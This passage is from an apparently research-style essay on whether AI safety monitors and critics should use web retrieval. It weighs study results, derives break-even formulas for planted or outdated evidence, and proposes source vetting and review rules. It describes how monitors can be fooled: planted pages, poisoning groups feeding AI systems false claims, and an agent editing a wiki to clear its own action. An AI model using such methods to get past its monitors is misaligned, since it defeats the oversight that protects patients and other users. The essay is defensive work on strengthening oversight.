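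Reputable sites also carry text from users. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov recall the Zhemao hoaxes, in which one editor wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history on Chinese Wikipedia. They went undiscovered for over a decade. Antipov reports that Reddit responded to the Cornell study by saying it has long fought spam, bots and coordinated campaigns. Moderation helps, but it varies between communities, and a 13-word remark is harder to notice than a page of advertising. It is better to vet parts of a site separately than to vet the site as a whole. A newspaper's articles and its readers' comments have different authors, so the monitor should receive them as separate documents. None of the three systems in the Cornell study filtered the text within a page.

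A page can also change after someone has approved it, through an edit, a break-in or the sale of a lapsed domain. Keeping the approved copy and holding changes for review protects against this. But if a monitor waits a week before accepting edits, it will keep using the old limit for a week after a medical society lowers a drug's maximum dose. Operators could accept urgent changes from a few publishers immediately, provided the changes arrive through a channel that outsiders can't use.

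Copied reports are harder to judge because they look like independent confirmation. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group of 46,000 followers devoted to feeding false information to AI systems. Such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Another report by Antipov describes a similar rabies hoax, in which fake posts, screenshots and a sham website helped the story get past the filters. A monitor that counts pages would count a post, a screenshot of the post and a site that repeats it as three sources. It should instead trace each report to its origin and count each origin once. Software can find copied wording fairly easily but will often miss a rewritten copy, so a monitor that can't establish where two reports came from shouldn't treat their agreement as strong evidence.

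The last objection is that people dispute reputation ratings, sometimes with good reason. Schuster and colleagues argue that no ranking of sources is right in every context, because lobbyists can capture institutions and an individual may know more than an official body. They cite a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, although a general ranking would put newspapers above individuals. Ordinary readers can't replace expert raters, since Ge and colleagues' annotators rated 95.8% of mainstream news sources as credible or neutral. But expert ratings also miss a lot. Media Bias/Fact Check had marked only 30% of the misleading sources as unreliable.

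Operators can partly address this problem by relying less on general reputation and more on narrower facts, such as who owns a site, who can edit a page and whether the publisher is responsible for the matter in question. People with different politics can usually agree on these facts. A medical society, for example, is the authority on what its own guideline says, whatever anyone thinks of its other opinions. This approach works less well for political claims, because no publisher is responsible for them in the same way. For those claims, the operator can at least publish the list of sources and let people contest it.

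### Evidence the judged party could have written

Whichever method an operator chooses, a monitor should not count as independent evidence anything that the party it is judging could have written. Let j be that party and W(d) be everyone who could have written or altered document d. Then

independent support = number of separate origins among the supporting documents for which j is not in W(d)

Suppose the seller runs the chatbot that tells patients 60 mg, and the critic finds support for that answer on the seller's page and four other sites. If the seller controls all five, they provide no independent support. Similarly, if an AI agent can edit the company wiki, a wiki page that lists an action as approved is not enough to clear the agent's action, even if a person probably wrote the page. The monitor can seldom find out who wrote a page, so it should judge the page by who could have written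 it.

The monitor needs another source only before it accepts a disputed claim that favors the party making it. A party often knows more about its own affairs than anyone else, so the monitor can still read what the party has written and may learn from it what to look for. It can also accept an admission that goes against the party's interests.

Documents that the judged system has selected are a milder case. A chatbot that attaches three genuine web pages to its answer didn't write them, but it may have left out a fourth that disagrees, so the critic should run its own search. On an open forum, W(d) includes anyone who can open an account, so a forum post can't independently support a disputed claim unless the monitor can verify who wrote it.

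## Whether retrieval makes monitors more accurate on balance

An operator can avoid every planted or outdated document by turning retrieval off. That makes sense only if bad documents reduce the monitor's accuracy more than good ones increase it.

To find out whether retrieval makes monitors more accurate on balance, researchers would have to run the same monitor on the same cases under four conditions: no retrieval, clean evidence, outdated evidence and planted evidence. They do not appear to have published all four results for any safety monitor. The ADMIT tests cover clean and planted evidence for fact-checkers. Ahmed and colleagues tested no evidence, current evidence and outdated evidence, but for question answering. Most other studies compare a monitor that doesn't search with one that searches the live web, and nobody has checked those search results for bad pages.

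### A critic that checks facts on the web

Findeis and colleagues built a critic that chooses the better of two answers. They adapted the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), which Wei and colleagues published in 2024 for checking long answers. SAFE splits an answer into single facts, rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, and searches the web to see whether it is supported. It also ignores facts that are irrelevant to the question, but Findeis and colleagues dropped that step because they wanted every false statement to count. Their critic runs up to three searches per fact by default. A language model then reads both answers and the findings, and picks the better answer.

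The main test used 100 pairs of answers. GPT-4o-mini wrote both answers in each pair, and the researchers added one to three factual errors to one of them by hand. A simple GPT-4o judge, asked only which answer was better, agreed with the correct label on 63% of pairs without fact-checking and 81% with it. Another GPT-4o judge, whose longer instructions told it to write its own answer first, scored 78% without fact-checking and 80% with it. The longer instructions alone therefore improved the simple judge's score almost as much as fact-checking did.

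The 18-point gain may not be due to searching alone. The fact-checking critic has its own prompts, and it returned the original judge's verdict on only about 2% of these pairs, so the 81% and the 80% come from almost the same system. Splitting the answers into facts could explain some of the improvement over the simple judge. In a closer comparison, Findeis and colleagues gave both judges direct access to web search and a code interpreter without the rest of the system. Neither improved notably, and the better-prompted judge often stopped giving its verdict in a form the software could read.

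The full system also ran code to check programming and maths answers. On competition-level programming, it raised the better-prompted judge's agreement from 38% to 72%. On simple programming tasks, where GPT-4-class judges already scored above 97%, it lowered agreement by up to nine points. The better-prompted judge did better without tools on one set of hard maths problems, but tools raised its score from 88% to 93% on another set. Code execution isn't retrieval, but these results also suggest that outside checks help most where the judge is weak.

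On general chat and safety prompts, agreement fell by at most about two points. The system used its tools on only about 26% of these items and kept the original verdict on the rest, so a two-point fall overall would mean a fall of nearly eight points on the items where it used tools.

Findeis and colleagues inspected 30 of the system's failures on these prompts and found that it had chosen the wrong tool in nine. For example, it sometimes fact-checked two replies to a dangerous request and chose the more accurate one, when it should have chosen the one that refused. This can happen even if every retrieved page is accurate, because the judge was supposed to decide which reply was safe, and fact-checking only tests whether a reply is true.

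The language model was the system's only check on the search results, so its 81% result is weak evidence of how well the system would do if somebody had planted pages about the facts it was checking.

### Fact-checkers with and without search

The largest gains come from *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, which tested whether models could reproduce the ratings that PolitiFact, a professional fact-checking site, had given to 6,137 political claims. The score was macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for PolitiFact's six ratings. Models without search scored about 0.1 to 0.3. The search versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.50 and 0.35 higher than the ordinary versions. Two Gemini models did worse with search, but they almost never cited a web page, so they may have made little use of what they found.

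Curated summaries of PolitiFact's articles helped even more, raising F1 by 233% on average. But each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the top three results 96% of the time. The GPT search models also cited PolitiFact's article on the claim in nearly half of their answers. These results show that retrieval works very well when a trusted source has already judged the claim and the monitor can find that judgement, but they are much weaker evidence about claims that nobody has checked.

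Retrieval showed no benefit on legal claims. In *CaseFacts*, Putta, Devasier and Li (2026) asked GPT-4o whether 500 everyday statements about US Supreme Court rulings were supported, refuted or based on a ruling that the court had since overruled. Accuracy was 60.0% from built-in knowledge and 57.4% with web search, a difference of 13 claims that could be chance. They attribute the lower accuracy to searches that returned loosely related cases. A better retriever might help. Training one small embedding model on their data raised the share of relevant cases in its top five results from 54% to as much as 79%, but they did not test whether this improved the verdicts.

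*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on nine collections of claims. It measured ROC-AUC, the percentage chance that a system rates a random false claim as more suspicious than a random true one, so guessing scores 50. The models averaged 72.0 when they judged claims from memory and 77.5 when they also read five search snippets. The model that scored highest from memory gained 3.0 points with the snippets, and the one that scored lowest gained 7.4.

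GPT-4.1, a much larger model, scored 84.0 from memory, so an operator might gain more by switching to a larger model than by adding search to a small one. Vazhentsev and colleagues did not test GPT-4.1 with search. They trained a detector that reads a small model's internal activity as it processes a claim. With Llama 3.1, the detector matched the same model with search in about a twentieth of the computing time. The detector reads no documents, so nobody can mislead it by planting one, but it can't learn about events after the model's training.

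Retrieval can return poor evidence even when nobody has tampered with the corpus. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), a fact-checker that searched once judged 38% of 63 real-world claims correctly. The same model judged 87% correctly when given the evidence that the dataset's builders had recorded for each claim. On 55 climate claims, the figures were 60% and 71%. Removing every planted page would not close these gaps, because the system wasn't finding the right documents.

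### Detecting malicious software

In *Detecting Malicious Source Code in PyPI Packages with LLMs*, Ibiyo, Louangdy and colleagues (2025) tested whether retrieval helps spot malware in PyPI, the public library from which Python programmers download code. They gave Llama-3.1-8B one of three reference collections: descriptions of known malware patterns, security advisories from GitHub, or installation files from malicious packages. Its F1 score for malicious packages was between 0.44 and 0.52. Without retrieval, Llama-3-70B scored 0.59 and GPT-4o-mini 0.86.

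Ibiyo and colleagues conclude that retrieval itself is at fault, not the collections. Their experiment cannot show this, because the models tested without retrieval were different from those tested with it, and probably stronger. Model choice matters a great deal for this task. In *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026), average F1 ranged from 0.40 to 0.99 across 13 models.

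The collections also had obvious weaknesses. The GitHub advisories for PyPI covered vulnerabilities but not malware. The installation files came only from malicious packages, so the model retrieved only examples of malware. With those files, about two-thirds of the packages it flagged were harmless. Class-RAG, which did gain from retrieval, always fetches both safe and unsafe examples.

Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on package descriptions raised its F1 to 0.97, so training clearly worked better than retrieval for this task. Zeshan, Di Sipio and colleagues (2026), in *Many hands make light work*, later reached 99.5% accuracy with several cooperating models, higher than the retrieval-based systems in their comparison. But Ibiyo and colleagues cite a security monitor for unusual behaviour in the Linux kernel that became more accurate when its builders added retrieval.

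### How much bad evidence cancels the gain

Let A0 be a monitor's accuracy without retrieval, Ac its accuracy with clean evidence, and Ap its accuracy with contaminated evidence, whether planted or outdated. If a share c of its cases has contaminated evidence, then

accuracy with retrieval = (1 − c) × Ac + c × Ap

Retrieval stops helping when this falls to A0. Solving for c gives the break-even share:

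q = (Ac − A0) / (Ac − Ap)

Findeis and colleagues' results can illustrate this, with their ordinary search results standing in for clean evidence. They did not measure Ap, so it has to be assumed. A value of 25% is plausible for a strong attack, since ADMIT left fact-checkers with at most that accuracy on average when half of the ten passages they read were planted. The simple judge would then break even at

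q = (81 − 63) / (81 − 25) ≈ 32%

and the better-prompted judge at

q = (80 − 78) / (80 − 25) ≈ 4%

The table shows how the answer changes with the assumption.

| Assumed accuracy with contaminated evidence | Break-even share, simple judge | Break-even share, better-prompted judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22% | 2.5% |
| 25% | 32% | 4% |
| 50% | 58% | 7% |

These are illustrations, not estimates for any real monitor. The better-prompted judge gains only about two pairs out of 100, so the true gain could be zero, and then any contamination would make search harmful on balance. Still, the table shows that search adds little to a monitor that is already good without it, and that a small amount of bad evidence can cancel the gain.

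The same reasoning applies to outdated documents. On Ahmed and colleagues' 87 medical questions, GPT-5.5 kept only nine of its 83 correct answers after reading an outdated document. Suppose current documents would make all 87 answers right, and outdated ones would correct none of the four wrong answers. Accuracy would then be 95% from memory, 100% with current documents and 10% with outdated ones. Retrieval would lower overall accuracy if more than about 5% of questions came with an outdated document.

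As models learn more, A0 rises and the benefit of looking up well-known facts shrinks. The benefit should last longer for recent events and private policies.

### When attackers choose the cases

The formula treats contaminated cases as a random sample. That assumption is doubtful for outdated documents, which cluster around recently changed rules, and wrong for planted ones.

Suppose the simple judge handles 10,000 cases a day, and attackers plant evidence for 20 of them. The contaminated share is 0.2%, far below break-even, and searching raises the number of correct verdicts from 6,300 to about 8,090. On the 20 targeted cases, however, the judge gets five right with search, compared with about 13 without it. If those are the cases where a wrong verdict could kill a patient, the operator may be worse off despite the better average. An attacker who finds a planted page that works can also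 submit the same kind of case repeatedly, which raises the contaminated share.

The calculation can allow for this by giving errors in contaminated cases a higher cost. If each one costs w times as much as an ordinary error, then

q = (Ac − A0) / [(Ac − A0) + w × (A0 − Ap)]

When w is 1, this formula is the same as the earlier one. If w is 10 and Ap stays at 25%, the simple judge's break-even share falls from 32% to 4.5%, and the better-prompted judge's falls from about 4% to 0.4%.

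Even with clean evidence, false alarms and missed harms may not be equally serious. Suppose retrieval prevents 20 false alarms in every 1,000 cases but adds five missed harms. Accuracy rises by 1.5 percentage points, but the monitor has become worse if a missed harm is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. She and colleagues found this kind of trade-off in their guardrails, which raised fewer false alarms but passed more harmful queries when given harmless passages. An operator should therefore measure false alarms and missed harms separately before deciding whether to use retrieval.

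### Searching only when unsure

Badshah and colleagues' judge retrieves selectively, searching only when it is unsure. *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) presents a fact-checker that either gives a verdict or writes another search query, depending on how confident the model is. It performed about as well as other fact-checkers that searched more, including SAFE, and cut search costs by a factor of 16.5 on average.

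Xie and colleagues also tested a version that could not search at all. The table shows F1 for detecting false claims.

| Collection of claims | GPT-4o, may search | GPT-4o, no search | GPT-4o-mini, may search | GPT-4o-mini, no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FacTool-QA | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| FELM-WK | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| BingCheck | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

Search helped the smaller model on all three collections but GPT-4o on only one. Each collection had 42 to 85 false claims, so the smaller differences may be chance. In a separate test with GPT-4o-mini, forcing the system to search at least once or twice nearly doubled its search costs without making it more accurate. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) cites a study of search agents by McCleary and Ghawaly in which accuracy levelled off after about three searches.

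Unnecessary searches can also make answers less accurate. *PAIRS* (2025) gives an example in which a question-answering model correctly compared two people's birth dates from memory. With retrieval, it found the birth year of only one and answered wrongly. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) gives examples from several models whose answers became less factual after a web search.

The break-even formula shows why selective retrieval can improve accuracy. Suppose a monitor is right 50% of the time when unsure, 80% with clean evidence and 25% with contaminated evidence. Retrieval then helps in those unsure cases as long as the evidence is contaminated in less than 30/55, or about 55%, of them. If the monitor is already right 95% of the time when confident, and clean evidence doesn't improve on that, any contamination in those cases lowers its accuracy.

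The uncertain cases are also the ones where ADMIT succeeded most often, though. Selective retrieval therefore works best together with source vetting.

The benefit of retrieval also depends on the model having low confidence when it is wrong. In the kidney-drug example, a critic trained before the society withdrew its guideline might be quite confident that 40 mg is correct and never look it up. An operator can require a search wherever rules change often, however confident the model is. The prompt can also change a model's confidence without changing its knowledge. GPT-4o-mini settled most BingCheck claims without searching when Xie and colleagues let it write out its reasoning, but searched at least once for most of them when they didn't.

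*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* reports a less encouraging result. The fact-checker it tested searched once for every claim and again only if it was unsure, which happened for 25% of the real-world claims and 31% of the climate claims. Accuracy rose from 38.1% to 47.6% on the real-world claims but fell from 60.0% to 56.4% on the climate claims. The samples were small, so this amounts to six more correct verdicts on the real-world claims and two fewer on the climate claims.

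### Comparing verdicts with and without evidence

A monitor can also judge each case twice, once from memory and once with retrieved documents, and send the case for review if the verdicts differ. This catches planted pages that overturn a correct verdict from memory, but it misses cases where the monitor was already wrong and the planted page reinforces the error, because the two verdicts then match.

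Useful evidence also changes verdicts. The fact-checking critic was right on 18 percentage points more pairs than the simple judge, so the two must have disagreed on at least 18% of pairs. An operator who reviewed every disagreement would have to check at least that share of cases even with no attack under way. For the better-prompted judge, where fact-checking added less accuracy, the minimum is 2%. The true numbers are probably higher, because fact-checking may also have made some correct verdicts wrong, which would offset some of the gains.

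A safety monitor could let retrieved evidence change its verdict from "safe" to "unsafe" immediately, but require review before changing it from "unsafe" to "safe". A planted page could then still cause false alarms, but could not by itself clear something the monitor would otherwise have blocked. This rule is more useful than always keeping the verdict from memory when the verdict with retrieval differs, which would make retrieval pointless. Researchers do not appear to have measured how well the rule works against planted evidence.

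Reviewers who search the web can also be misled. In *Confirmation bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), people who assessed GPT-4's answers became more confident in them after researching online, even when the answers were wrong. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people read the model's arguments for both possible answers before discussing the question with it. This did not improve accuracy overall, but it helped when the model was wrong. A reviewer should probably see the monitor's reasons and sources for both possible verdicts before looking anything up.
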